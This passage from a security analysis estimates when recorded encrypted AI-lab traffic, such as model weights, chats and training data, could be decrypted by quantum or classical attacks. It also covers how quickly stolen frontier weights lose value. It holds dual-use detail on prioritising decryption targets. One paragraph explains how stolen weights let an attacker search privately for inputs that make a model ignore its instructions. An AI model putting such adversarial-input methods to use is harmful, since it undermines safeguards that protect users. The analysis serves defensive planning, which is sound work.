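### Opening the recording

The same team built a testbed that runs the attack from start to finish for TLS 1.2, TLS 1.3, QUIC and SSH. They had no quantum computer, so they modified OpenSSL and OpenSSH, two widely used encryption programs, to record the private numbers that one would recover. A separate program then had to work out every session key from those numbers and the recorded traffic. The team compared the derived keys, byte for byte, with the real ones, and then used the derived keys to decrypt the traffic.

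The attack worked for every protocol, so recovering the private numbers is the only remaining obstacle. The experiment can't show whether a quantum computer will ever do that. The protocols differ in how much traffic an attacker can decrypt with a single recovered secret.

| Protocol and mode | What one quantum calculation opens |
|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 with the older RSA mode | Every recorded session that used that server key |
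| TLS 1.3, QUIC, and TLS 1.2 with fresh exchanges | One session, from beginning to end |
| Sessions resumed without a new exchange | The original session and the later ones that depend on it |
| SSH | The data up to the next key exchange |

QUIC encrypts even its opening messages, but anyone recording the traffic can decrypt them, because QUIC derives their keys from a connection ID that is sent unencrypted.

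After a first connection, a TLS 1.3 server can give the user a ticket that lets the two skip part of the opening exchange when they resume the session. In one mode of resumption, they still make fresh private numbers, so an adversary needs a separate quantum calculation to open the new session. In the other, they rely only on a secret from the earlier session, so an adversary that breaks the first session can open the later ones without another quantum calculation. The same is true of "early data", which a returning user sends before any new exchange has taken place. Blanco-Romero and colleagues recommend switching early data off and letting tickets expire after five minutes instead of a day.

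#### Why KeyUpdate adds no protection

TLS 1.3 has a feature called KeyUpdate, which changes the encryption keys in the middle of a connection. An adversary who has the old secret can compute the new one without another quantum calculation, because the two sides derive it from the old secret without adding a new random number. They use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

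Deriving each new key from the last with a one-way function helps against a thief who breaks into a server halfway through a transfer and steals the current key. The thief can't run the function backwards, so they can't decrypt the earlier part of the transfer. Someone who recorded the whole transfer can start from the beginning instead, using a quantum computer to recover the first secret from the opening exchange and an ordinary computer to apply the function as many times as the two sites did.

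The TLS 1.3 standard advises changing keys before about 24 million full-size records, or roughly 390 gigabytes, when AES runs in its usual mode. A 2-terabyte weights file sent over one connection would need about five changes, none of which would require any extra quantum work from the adversary. Engineers are drafting an extended version of the key change for TLS and QUIC that performs a fresh key exchange during the connection, but it isn't widely deployed yet.

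#### Why a fresh exchange costs another quantum run

SSH already does what the drafts propose. Each time it repeats its key exchange, the two sides pick new private numbers, so the old secret doesn't help the adversary find the new one.

For the 5-megabyte session that needs 37 quantum runs, Blanco-Romero and colleagues set OpenSSH to change keys after a nominal 64 kilobytes. At that rate the session would have needed nearly 80 runs, but in practice about twice the nominal amount passed between exchanges. They attribute this to padding, which OpenSSH counts towards the limit, but counting padding should make exchanges more frequent, so there is probably another cause. The extra exchanges added only 2.1 percent to the size of the recording. Padding messages also makes the adversary's task harder, but the sender has to transmit every added byte. A new key exchange adds only two or three kilobytes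 to the traffic and forces the adversary to do another run on a scarce quantum computer.

Changing keys during a session, however often, does not protect the start of that session. An adversary can read a password in the first four kilobytes with one run.

An hour per run is the paper's aggressive guess for some future machine. Its estimate for present designs is hours to days per key, based on about 100 billion Toffoli gates, a standard unit of work for a quantum computer. Those gate counts come from research published in 2017 and 2020, before the lower estimates of spring 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), from Google's quantum group, estimates that breaking a key of the same length takes no more than 90 million Toffoli gates, and would take minutes on one kind of hardware. At ten minutes a run, the 5-megabyte session would take about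 six hours.

### How many keys protect a real weights transfer

The experiment's 64-kilobyte limit is much lower than engineers normally use. According to its manual, OpenSSH defaults to a limit of one to four gigabytes, depending on the cipher, which is at least 16,000 times higher. With that default, the 5-megabyte session would contain one key exchange and need one quantum run.

Even the default limit matters for a 2-terabyte weights file. Decrypting the file would take about 2,000 runs with a new key exchange every gigabyte, or 500 with one every four gigabytes. For AES, the program's code appears to allow more data between exchanges than the manual says, up to 2³² blocks of 16 bytes, or about 69 gigabytes. That would reduce the number of runs to about 30. Because the default can differ this much between ciphers, a developer that wants to use rekeying as a defence should set the limit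 itself.

All of this applies only if the SSH connection uses a classical key exchange. The paper describes its target, an elliptic-curve method, as OpenSSH's default, but OpenSSH has used a hybrid exchange by default since version 9.0, released in 2022. If both machines run a recent version with standard settings, no known quantum attack can break the recorded key exchange. The exposed transfers are those that involve older software, other SSH programs or old settings that nobody has updated.

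Over TLS, the number of quantum runs an attacker needs depends on how many connections carry the file. One connection rarely fills a fast line, so file-transfer programs split a large file into parts and send several at once. Amazon's storage service, for example, accepts an upload in as many as 10,000 parts. If a program opened a new connection for each of those parts, the attacker would need 10,000 runs. Most programs send many parts over each connection, so the number is more likely to be between ten and a few hundred.

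Parallel connections also make the capture less certain. Network equipment often spreads connections over several fibres, and an adversary who taps only one of them gets only some of the parts. An incomplete copy may still be useful. Someone with 60 of 64 parts has most of the weights, and further training might repair some of the damage, depending on whether the gaps are concentrated in a few layers or spread across the model. An adversary may therefore need to recover fewer keys than the whole file would require.

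None of this was designed as a defence. If a developer rewrote its transfer program to use one fast connection, the program would be more efficient, but the adversary would need only a single run.

### The queue for the first machine

A machine that recovers one key an hour, running continuously, opens 8,760 sessions a year, while one that needs a month per key opens 12. Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate that the world generates on the order of ten trillion sessions a day. An adversary that recorded one percent of them for a year would have about 37 trillion, and the faster machine could open one in four billion of those in its first year.

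| Recording | Quantum runs | At one an hour | At one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights over one TLS connection | 1 | 1 hour | 1 month |
| Weights over 64 parallel TLS connections | 64 | Under 3 days | 5 years |
| Weights over SSH with an exchange every gigabyte | 2,000 | 12 weeks | 167 years |
| One researcher's work chat for a year, one connection per working day | 250 | 10 days | 21 years |

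At one key an hour, an adversary could open any of these recordings within a few months, and even the rekeyed SSH transfer would be worth the machine time if the model were important enough. At one key a month, the SSH transfer would be impractical, and the parallel transfer would occupy the machine for five years, by which time the weights might be worth very little.

Weights move up the queue for decryption because an adversary can find them in captured traffic. A two-terabyte transfer between a developer's training site and a cloud region, shortly before the developer releases a model, is almost certainly the weights. If the whole fibre link is encrypted, however, the adversary sees only a steady stream. Weights are also useful to whoever decrypts them, even without understanding who sent them or why. An adversary that has already stolen the same weights from a server has no reason to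 use a decryption run on them.

An algorithmic insight may be one message among the hundreds of thousands a company's staff send in a month, so the adversary's best option is to choose whose messages to decrypt. Chat programs tend to keep one connection open for hours, so breaking one key might expose everything a senior researcher wrote and read that day. At one key an hour, decrypting a year of that person's chat would take about ten days of machine time, and the chat would probably contain more than one useful recipe. If each key took a month, the adversary could read only twelve days of chat for each year of machine time, and would have to guess which days to choose.

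Training data varies more than the other secrets in its priority for decryption. A supplier's upload of expert-written solutions may be contained in a few large sessions that can be traced to a known company. Users' conversations are spread over millions of connections, nearly all of them worthless to a foreign state. They are a low priority, except for those of a few people whose addresses the adversary knows.

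An adversary deciding what to decrypt would weigh officials' messages about AI against everything else that governments encrypt, including unrelated military and diplomatic traffic. An evaluation report on a new model could be quite low on that list. It would rank higher if it sat in an archive of encrypted mail protected by one long-lived RSA key, because breaking that key would open the whole archive. Breaking an RSA key takes more quantum computation than breaking an elliptic-curve key of similar classical strength, but the difference hardly matters if the key opens ten years of a ministry's mail. Breaking long-term keys of this kind is probably the best use of an early quantum computer, so a developer that protects its backups with one makes itself a high-priority target.

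The order also depends on how fast each secret loses value. Suppose the machine can do one large job this year and another next year. Over a year's wait, weights with a two-year half-life lose 29 percent of their value, while diplomatic messages with a thirty-year half-life lose about 2 percent. The adversary therefore does better to open the weights first, even if the messages are worth more, unless they are worth more than about thirteen times as much.

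This strengthens the case for decrypting recent weights more than it does for old ones. At that half-life, a model recorded ten years before the machine arrived would have about 3 percent of its value left, and almost any other target would take priority over it. If the developer was still using the old key exchange, the adversary would gain more by decrypting last month's transfer than the archived one.

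Recordings will compete with other uses of the machine. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* warns that an attacker with a fast one could steal some cryptocurrencies while a payment is still waiting for confirmation, which might tempt a private owner more than any recording. Owners will also build more machines. Ten of them, each recovering a key every ten minutes, would open more than 500,000 sessions a year, and few of the recordings in the table would have to wait long. If it takes five years to reach that point, weights with a two-year half-life will be worth 82 percent less to the adversary, but messages with a thirty-year half-life will be worth only 11 percent less.

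## When public-key encryption might fail

Nobody can start decrypting the archive until someone can break a key. In a 2015 note, Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that someone would break RSA with 2,048-bit keys by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. With 2026 nearly over, nobody has publicly done it.

That doesn't make the forecast wrong, because Mosca gave a six in seven chance of getting through 2026 safely. If nobody has broken a key in secret either, we can update his one in two chance by subtracting the one in seven chance of a break by now, which leaves 5/14, and dividing by the remaining six in seven. The result is 5/12, or about a 42 percent chance of a break in the next five years. In the half-life model, that is a break rate λ of about 0.11 per year. Shaw's two curves give lower odds over the same period, 22 and 8 percent.

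### Whose date counts

The collapse time z ends when the first machine or method can break the keys in use, whether or not the public hears about it. A state that had one would want to keep it secret, since its targets would otherwise hurry to change their encryption. Britain kept its wartime reading of German Enigma traffic secret until the 1970s. *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, hinting at similar secrecy. In his clearest public warning, Aaronson compares quantum computing to nuclear fission, on which scientists stopped publishing between 1939 and 1940.

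It is safer to plan around the date when anyone first builds a quantum computer that can break public-key encryption, although the date that strictly matters is when the adversary holding the recording can decrypt it. A foreign intelligence service couldn't use a machine in California to decrypt its recordings. But outsiders know even less about when that service will be able to decrypt them, and spies can steal a method or copy a design.

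The keys also won't all fail at the same time. Most of the TLS and SSH sessions that carry AI secrets and still use the old methods rely on 256-bit elliptic curves. Breaking these takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA, so z for a recorded session is mainly the date when 256-bit curves fail. The RSA keys that protect some stored files and old email might last a little longer.

### How large a machine would have to be

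A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Physical qubits, which can be tiny superconducting circuits or single atoms, make far too many errors to run Shor's algorithm directly. Engineers plan to build each reliable "logical" qubit from hundreds of physical ones and constantly check them for errors. To estimate the machine's size, researchers therefore work out how many logical qubits the algorithm needs and how many physical qubits each one takes.

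*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours using 20 million noisy qubits* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking one 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. Under the same hardware assumptions, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million, with a run time of less than a week.

Most of the saving in qubits comes from a different way of doing the arithmetic. Researchers had widely assumed that a quantum computer needed at least 2,048 logical qubits to hold a 2,048-bit number while calculating with it. Gidney builds on a 2024 method that works with remainders after division by many small primes and keeps only an approximate total, so the machine never holds the whole number. This reduces the count to about 1,400 logical qubits, of which 1,280 are in storage at the busiest moment.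 Gidney packs the stored ones tightly, at 430 physical qubits each, while each active one takes 1,352. A work area adds about 170,000 physical qubits, bringing the total to just under 900,000, which he rounds up to a million.

The smaller machine is slower. It needs about nine runs of twelve hours each, or roughly five days once Gidney allows for failed runs. He sees no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without assuming better hardware.

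The hardware he assumes is already far beyond anything that exists. It is a flat grid of a million qubits, each linked to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations. Each round of error checking takes a microsecond, the control system reacts within ten microseconds, and the whole machine has to keep working for days.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by Google researchers, makes similar assumptions about errors and layout. It estimates that breaking a 256-bit curve would take minutes and require 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits, or fewer than 500,000 physical ones. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, compares this with a 2017 estimate of 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion Toffoli gates. Since then, the estimated number of logical qubits has roughly halved, but the number of gates has fallen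 more than two-thousandfold, with no change in hardware.

A few days after Google's paper, researchers at Oratomic, a quantum computing company, published a much lower estimate of the qubits needed. According to Valsorda, as few as 10,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve if distant qubits can interact directly, which makes error correction more efficient and seems possible in machines built from neutral atoms. The attack would be slower than Google's, but Valsorda points out that even one broken key a month could be catastrophic.

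| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Run time | Hardware it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, one error per thousand operations |
| Gidney, 2025 | 2,048-bit RSA | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Google, 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Superconducting qubits in a flat layout, same error rate |
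| Oratomic, 2026 | 256-bit curve | As few as 10,000 | Slower than Google's | Atoms that can interact at a distance |

*Quantum Horizon* puts the machines of 2026 at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, about 400 times too few for Google's design but only about eight times too few for Oratomic's. The same study lists demonstrations with up to 96 logical qubits, but that count overstates how close they are to breaking encryption. Gidney's design needs logical qubits that fail only about once in a million billion rounds of error checking, and those in present demonstrations fail far more often.

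### The case for a later date

The best-known sceptical argument is that quantum computers can barely factor anything. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number a quantum computer has factored "without cheating" is 15.

Fault tolerance, the theory of how error correction keeps a long computation on track, explains why quantum computers may not factor small numbers long before large ones. Adding physical qubits to a logical qubit makes it much better if their error rate is below a certain threshold, but worse if the rate is above it. A machine that could factor 35 with proper error correction would already need most of the equipment for factoring large numbers, so engineers have little reason to factor 35, 77 and 143 first. In a remark that Valsorda quotes, Aaronson compares asking for such a result to asking the Manhattan Project's physicists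 in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion.

The factoring record will give little warning before quantum computers can break real keys. According to Cloudflare, even conservative estimates put that less than three years after quantum computers overtake ordinary ones at factoring. An organisation that waits until they overtake to start a four-year migration would finish too late.

A better reason for scepticism is the scale of the hardware required. a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* finds that no public platform comes close to the hundreds of thousands or millions of qubits that Shor's algorithm needs, and that public progress doesn't support claims of a code-breaking machine before 2030 or well before 2035. a16z crypto invests in cryptocurrencies, which would benefit if such a machine arrived late, but its description of the hardware is fair. The Manhattan Project comparison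 also makes the optimists' case look slightly stronger than it is. By 1943 physicists had run a chain reaction, and the nearest equivalent so far is Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, which got below the critical error rate. Nobody has shown that the wiring, cooling and control of such a chip can be scaled up several thousandfold.

Oratomic's figure weakens this argument because it lowers the requirement to a size that atom-based machines might reach within a few years. But the figure depends on error-correction methods that nobody has run at that size. It is also much newer than Gidney's, so other researchers have had less time to find mistakes in it.

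Valsorda argues that people responsible for others' security should ask whether they can be sure no code-breaking machine will exist in 2030, rather than whether one will, as the sceptics do. He thinks a non-expert who listens to the experts can't honestly put the chance below 1 percent, and that a few percent is already more risk than cryptographers normally accept. He would hold this view even if such a machine would most likely not be built in our lifetimes.

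This is a convincing reason to migrate now, but it is little help in estimating when z will be. The same is true of official deadlines. Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg of Google have set 2029 for the company's migration, which Valsorda describes as more aggressive than any earlier deadline. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives the US government's dates as the end of 2030 for key exchange in its most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Gidney supports deprecating vulnerable systems after 2030, though he says he doesn't expect a large enough machine by then, because he doesn't want security to depend on slow progress. A deadline reflects the risks that the people who set it refuse to take, so 2029 is better read as an early date for such a machine that Google takes seriously than as its best guess.

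### Breaks found by AI

Mosca's "or some other method" now looks like a more realistic threat. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had improved the best known attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, after 60 hours of work. The attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength, although human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Nobody relied on HAWK yet, so the damage was small, but the result made it much easier to imagine AI finding an attack on a system in real use.

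In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had learned to break RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces them to a blog comment by Aaronson, which he later struck through, and to a social media post that Elon Musk amplified. On 30 November, Anthropic instead published four theoretical papers on lattices, the regular grids of points that underlie ML-KEM and its counterpart for signatures, ML-DSA.

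One paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems underlying both standards. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the algorithm is much slower than older methods at the key sizes people use and beats them only at far larger ones. Reviewers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that an attack would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in "unstructured" lattices, which lack the repeating pattern that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient.

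The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, concluded that the attack "falls far short" of breaking the current standards. It recommended continuing the migration because a far smaller quantum computer would break the old methods. But the group expects others to improve the attack soon and wants NIST to standardise methods that rest on different mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

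None of this shortens z for traffic already recorded under elliptic curves, because the papers concern the replacement. They matter for recordings made after the migration, which now have their own collapse time. A hybrid of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM wouldn't help against this attack, since any quantum computer large enough to run it could easily break the curve too. The hybrid would still help if someone found a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer.

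#### What officials have only hinted at

Two days after the papers came out, the NSA urged the operators of US national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its announcement referred to "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", which AI companies had disclosed to the government. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the discoveries or the affected systems.

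In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken, or much weaker than cryptographers believed. He thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would pose no significant threat without a leap in quantum hardware, and the agencies mention no such leap. His main evidence that the attack targets these curves is a list of algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. The list includes the common 256-bit curves but not RSA, and the NSA accepts RSA and the larger curve P-384 as stopgaps.

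That list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the NSA introduces it as examples of algorithms outside its approved suites, and the older of those suites already allowed RSA and P-384 but no 256-bit curve. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* reports a similar objection from the security specialist Ryan Hurst, who says the NSA dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 in 2015 and no attack on it ever came to light. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who calls the claim that these curves are broken a hypothesis without public support.

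The companies' behaviour is stronger evidence. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* states that the company "understands" there has been a substantial classical (non-quantum) advance against at least one widely used public-key system, though nobody has told it the details. Mozilla is assuming that well-resourced states could now break at least one such system, which it calls an "immediate but narrow threat". Where a hybrid isn't available, it will have Firefox prefer P-384 to the 256-bit curves. Cybernews reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told the public that technology companies had been "briefed on something" and that he couldn't give all the details. He also included RSA among the methods to worry about, which doesn't fit Valsorda's reading.

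An unpublished classical attack therefore probably exists. It is much less certain whether it works on real keys at a price a state could pay, or whether any foreign government has it. But AI companies have had trouble keeping their systems secure, and a mathematical method is much easier to steal than a quantum computer. In CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, says that data already stolen by adversaries is now "on an even tighter clock".

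For harvested traffic, an attack of this kind would be worse than a quantum computer in one respect, because its owner could start decrypting the archive at once on existing hardware, without outsiders seeing a machine under construction. If breaking each key still took a great deal of computing time, the owner would choose targets as carefully as the operator of a slow quantum computer would. The attack would also make forged signatures an immediate problem.

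### A range for z

As of December 2026, defensible estimates of when the chance of a break reaches 50% range from 2029 to the mid-2040s, with a central estimate around 2036. The three scenarios below convert that range into a delay d and a break rate λ for the half-life model. These values are judgements.

In the early scenario, either a classical attack on 256-bit curves already exists and spreads or becomes easier to run, or atom-based quantum computers grow as fast as Oratomic's figure would allow. There is no safe period, so d is 0. With a λ of 0.25, the chance that the encryption has failed reaches 50% in late 2029, the year of Google's deadline.

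The middle scenario assumes steady progress in quantum hardware and leaves out the hints of December. It sets the chance of a break at zero for three years, then uses a λ of 0.1, close to the rate implied by Mosca's updated forecast. The chance of a break within five years is 18 percent, and it reaches 50 percent in 2036, roughly matching the earlier of Shaw's two curves.

The late scenario assumes that the sceptics are right about scaling and that no classical attack is practical. It sets λ to zero for the first ten years and to 0.07 after that.

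| Scenario | d | λ | Even odds by | Expected share left, half-life of 2 years | Expected share left, half-life of 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 0.25 | 2029 | 42% | 92% |
| Middle | 3 | 0.1 | 2036 | 8% | 76% |
| Late | 10 | 0.07 | 2046 | 0.5% | 60% |

The middle scenario deserves the most weight because it rests on published estimates and a survey, while the early one depends partly on an attack that nobody has described in public. The early scenario still deserves some weight. If the agencies or the companies confirm a practical attack on 256-bit curves, the early scenario becomes the central case for most recorded traffic, and z is zero for any key that the attack's owner already has the resources to break.

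The choice of scenario changes the result by a factor of about 80 for a secret with a two-year half-life, but only by about half for one with a thirty-year half-life. The risk to secrets that fade within a few years therefore depends heavily on whether the early scenario occurs.

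## How fast frontier model weights lose their value

The earlier examples used a placeholder half-life of two years for model weights. The right figure depends on what the adversary wants the weights for. A model that no longer gives anyone a commercial advantage can still help someone write malware or fool a machine that runs the same model.

### What a thief gains from the weights

Most of the value of a frontier model's weights comes from the model's lead over other available models. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without paying for the research and computing that produced it. Once anyone can download an equally good model, there is little reason to want the stolen one.

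The weights also contain dangerous capabilities that the developer keeps from ordinary users. It does this largely with filters and account bans, which are not part of the weights, so someone who had the weights could use the model without them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 uses the same base model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards on questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a question triggers a filter, an older model answers instead.

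Finally, the weights help with attacks on systems that run the model. An attacker who has only the public interface must find a harmful input by trial and error, and the provider may notice. With the weights, the attacker can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the model's output, and search in private for one that makes it ignore its instructions or misread an image. Such inputs often work on a model's descendants too, meaning later models trained from the same base, so the weights of Mythos 5 would probably help an attacker against Fable 5. (Weights can also reveal pieces of their training data, which loses value at its own rate.)

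### How quickly other models catch up

The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is the best available measure of how long a lead lasts. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, from January 2023 to October 2025, and that the lag was four months and the gap 8 points from January to May 2026.

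To estimate the four-month lag, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day in the period and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This test is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

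The 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. Epoch AI adds that the true lag may be longer, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their makers tune them harder for the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models.

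The most detailed evidence on hacking skills comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as taking apart a program to find a flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

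AISI warns that this doesn't predict how fast open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Later tests suggest catching up could take longer. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a stronger open model released in July, it still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. A summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models' lag in hacking at six to seven months as of October 2026.

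Other measures give similar results. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had used outside data to put the general lag at four to eight months.

| What the comparison covers | Open models' lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
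| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| yaroslavvb's calculation, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |

Open models can take much longer than average to match a particular closed model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the first open model to score higher on Epoch AI's index was Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, sixteen months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a separate benchmark.

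A model's commercial value can also outlast its benchmark lead. Customers kept paying for closed models after DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, came close to them in tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which is surely an exaggeration. It also argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If so, the leading companies now lose more business when open models match theirs on benchmarks than they did in 2025.

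#### Time at the top and the cost of a replacement

Closed rivals overtake a model sooner than open rivals do. Epoch AI counted 17 models that led its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held first place for about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 had held it for 352 days. Artificial Analysis' page *GPT-6 Astra* already labels that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, "deprecated" and recommends GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

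Seven weeks is too short an estimate of how long the leading model's weights keep their value. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and a thief who can't get the new leader's weights would still want the old one's. But the figure does show how quickly the best weights in the world are overtaken, even though they remain very good.

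A thief could also train an equally good model, and doing so gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the computing needed for a given level of capability about sixfold per year. If training a model took $1 billion of computing today, matching it in three years would take about $5 million (a billion divided by 6 × 6 × 6), even if chips got no cheaper. At that rate, the cost halves about every four and a half months. This falling cost matters most for a state with its own capable developers. A state without them might still want the stolen file, although it could also download an open model.

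### A recording from September 2026, opened in 2030

Suppose an adversary recorded the encrypted weights of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when it led Epoch AI's index with 167 points, and decrypts them at the end of 2030. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, it will have reached about 227 by then. The stolen model would be about 60 points behind, roughly one and a half times the 41-point gap between GPT-4 and Astra.

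If open models stayed 8 points behind the frontier, they would pass Astra in the spring of 2027. By the end of 2030, after waiting four years to decrypt Astra, the adversary could download an open model about 50 points better.

These projections extrapolate a trend that has changed before. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards, while models that don't reason at length before answering have gained only 6 a year. If the whole frontier slowed to 6 points a year, Astra would be 26 points behind at the end of 2030. That is still a large gap, as wide as the one between o1-mini, from September 2024, and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

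An adversary who recorded GPT-4's encrypted weights in March 2023 and decrypted them today would have a model that scores about 126. In August 2025, OpenAI released a better model for free, gpt-oss-20b, which scores about 137 and is small enough to run on a good home computer. By Epoch AI's estimates, training it took roughly one fortieth of the compute used for GPT-4, not counting any larger models that helped to teach it.

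### From lag to half-life

We can turn the lag into a half-life by assuming that the value of the lead is proportional to the number of points by which the stolen model beats the best open one. The stolen model starts 8 points ahead, and open models gain 14 points a year, so half of the lead is gone after three and a half months. If public benchmarks show only half of the true gap, the lead is 16 points and losing half of it takes seven months. If open models also gained only 6 points a year, it would take sixteen months. Six months is a reasonable central estimate.

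Frontier models probably keep their lead in dangerous capabilities somewhat longer. Open models' lag in hacking is at the upper end of the measured lags, and their developers may withhold the most harmful abilities. One year seems a fair central estimate, with a range from six months to two years.

No one has measured how quickly model weights lose their value for attacking running systems. Commercial services often retire a model within a couple of years, but an organisation that has built one into its equipment may keep it far longer. The table assumes a half-life of five years, a guess that could be wrong by a factor of two either way.

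The last three columns show what the half-life model gives with the three scenarios for the collapse of public-key encryption.

| Part of the value | Half-life | Early break | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over freely available models | 6 months | 15% | 0.1% | Almost nothing |
| Dangerous capability beyond open models | 1 year | 27% | 1.6% | Under 0.01% |
| Attacks on systems that run the model | 5 years | 64% | 28% | 8% |

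If the lead makes up 75 percent of the file's original value, dangerous capability 20 percent and attacks on running systems 5 percent, the expected share of that value left at decryption is 20 percent in the early scenario, 1.8 percent in the middle one and 0.4 percent in the late one. In the middle scenario, attacks on running systems account for more than three quarters of what is left.

The half-life that fits is about eight months in the early scenario, a year in the middle one, and nearly two years in the late one, because by then only the slowly fading part of the value is left. Eight months to two years is therefore a defensible range for frontier weights as a whole, with one year as the best single figure. The earlier examples used two years, the cautious end of that range.

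### What could keep old weights valuable

The claim that weights expire is more accurate for the lead they provide than for the rest of their value. A model that can find and exploit software flaws will still be able to do so in ten years, and the software it can attack may still be running. But stealing the model makes less difference over time. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, according to another summary in Epoch AI's collection. An adversary that already has such a model gains little from decrypting an older one with similar capabilities.

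The older model may also cost more to run. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, an attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. These prices include the seller's margin, so they are only a rough guide to what a thief would pay for computing.

This argument depends on open models acquiring the same dangerous abilities, and some people want to prevent that. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the critic Papadatos as saying the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, answers that the systems that stop one attack can help to stop millions more. If critics succeed in keeping, say, help with biological weapons out of open models,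 stolen weights that provide it will stay dangerous for longer, because thieves won't be able to get the same help from a free download. Developers will therefore need to keep those weights secret for longer. That is still no reason to release dangerous models, since nobody can withdraw one afterwards, as AISI notes.

Open releases could also stop for commercial reasons. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was the first open model to pass GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but Meta offered its later model Muse Spark only as a service. Alibaba has also kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed. Even if open releases stopped, the frontier models' lead would still shrink for an adversary with good developers at home. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so the open-weight lag also roughly measures how far China's own industry is behind.

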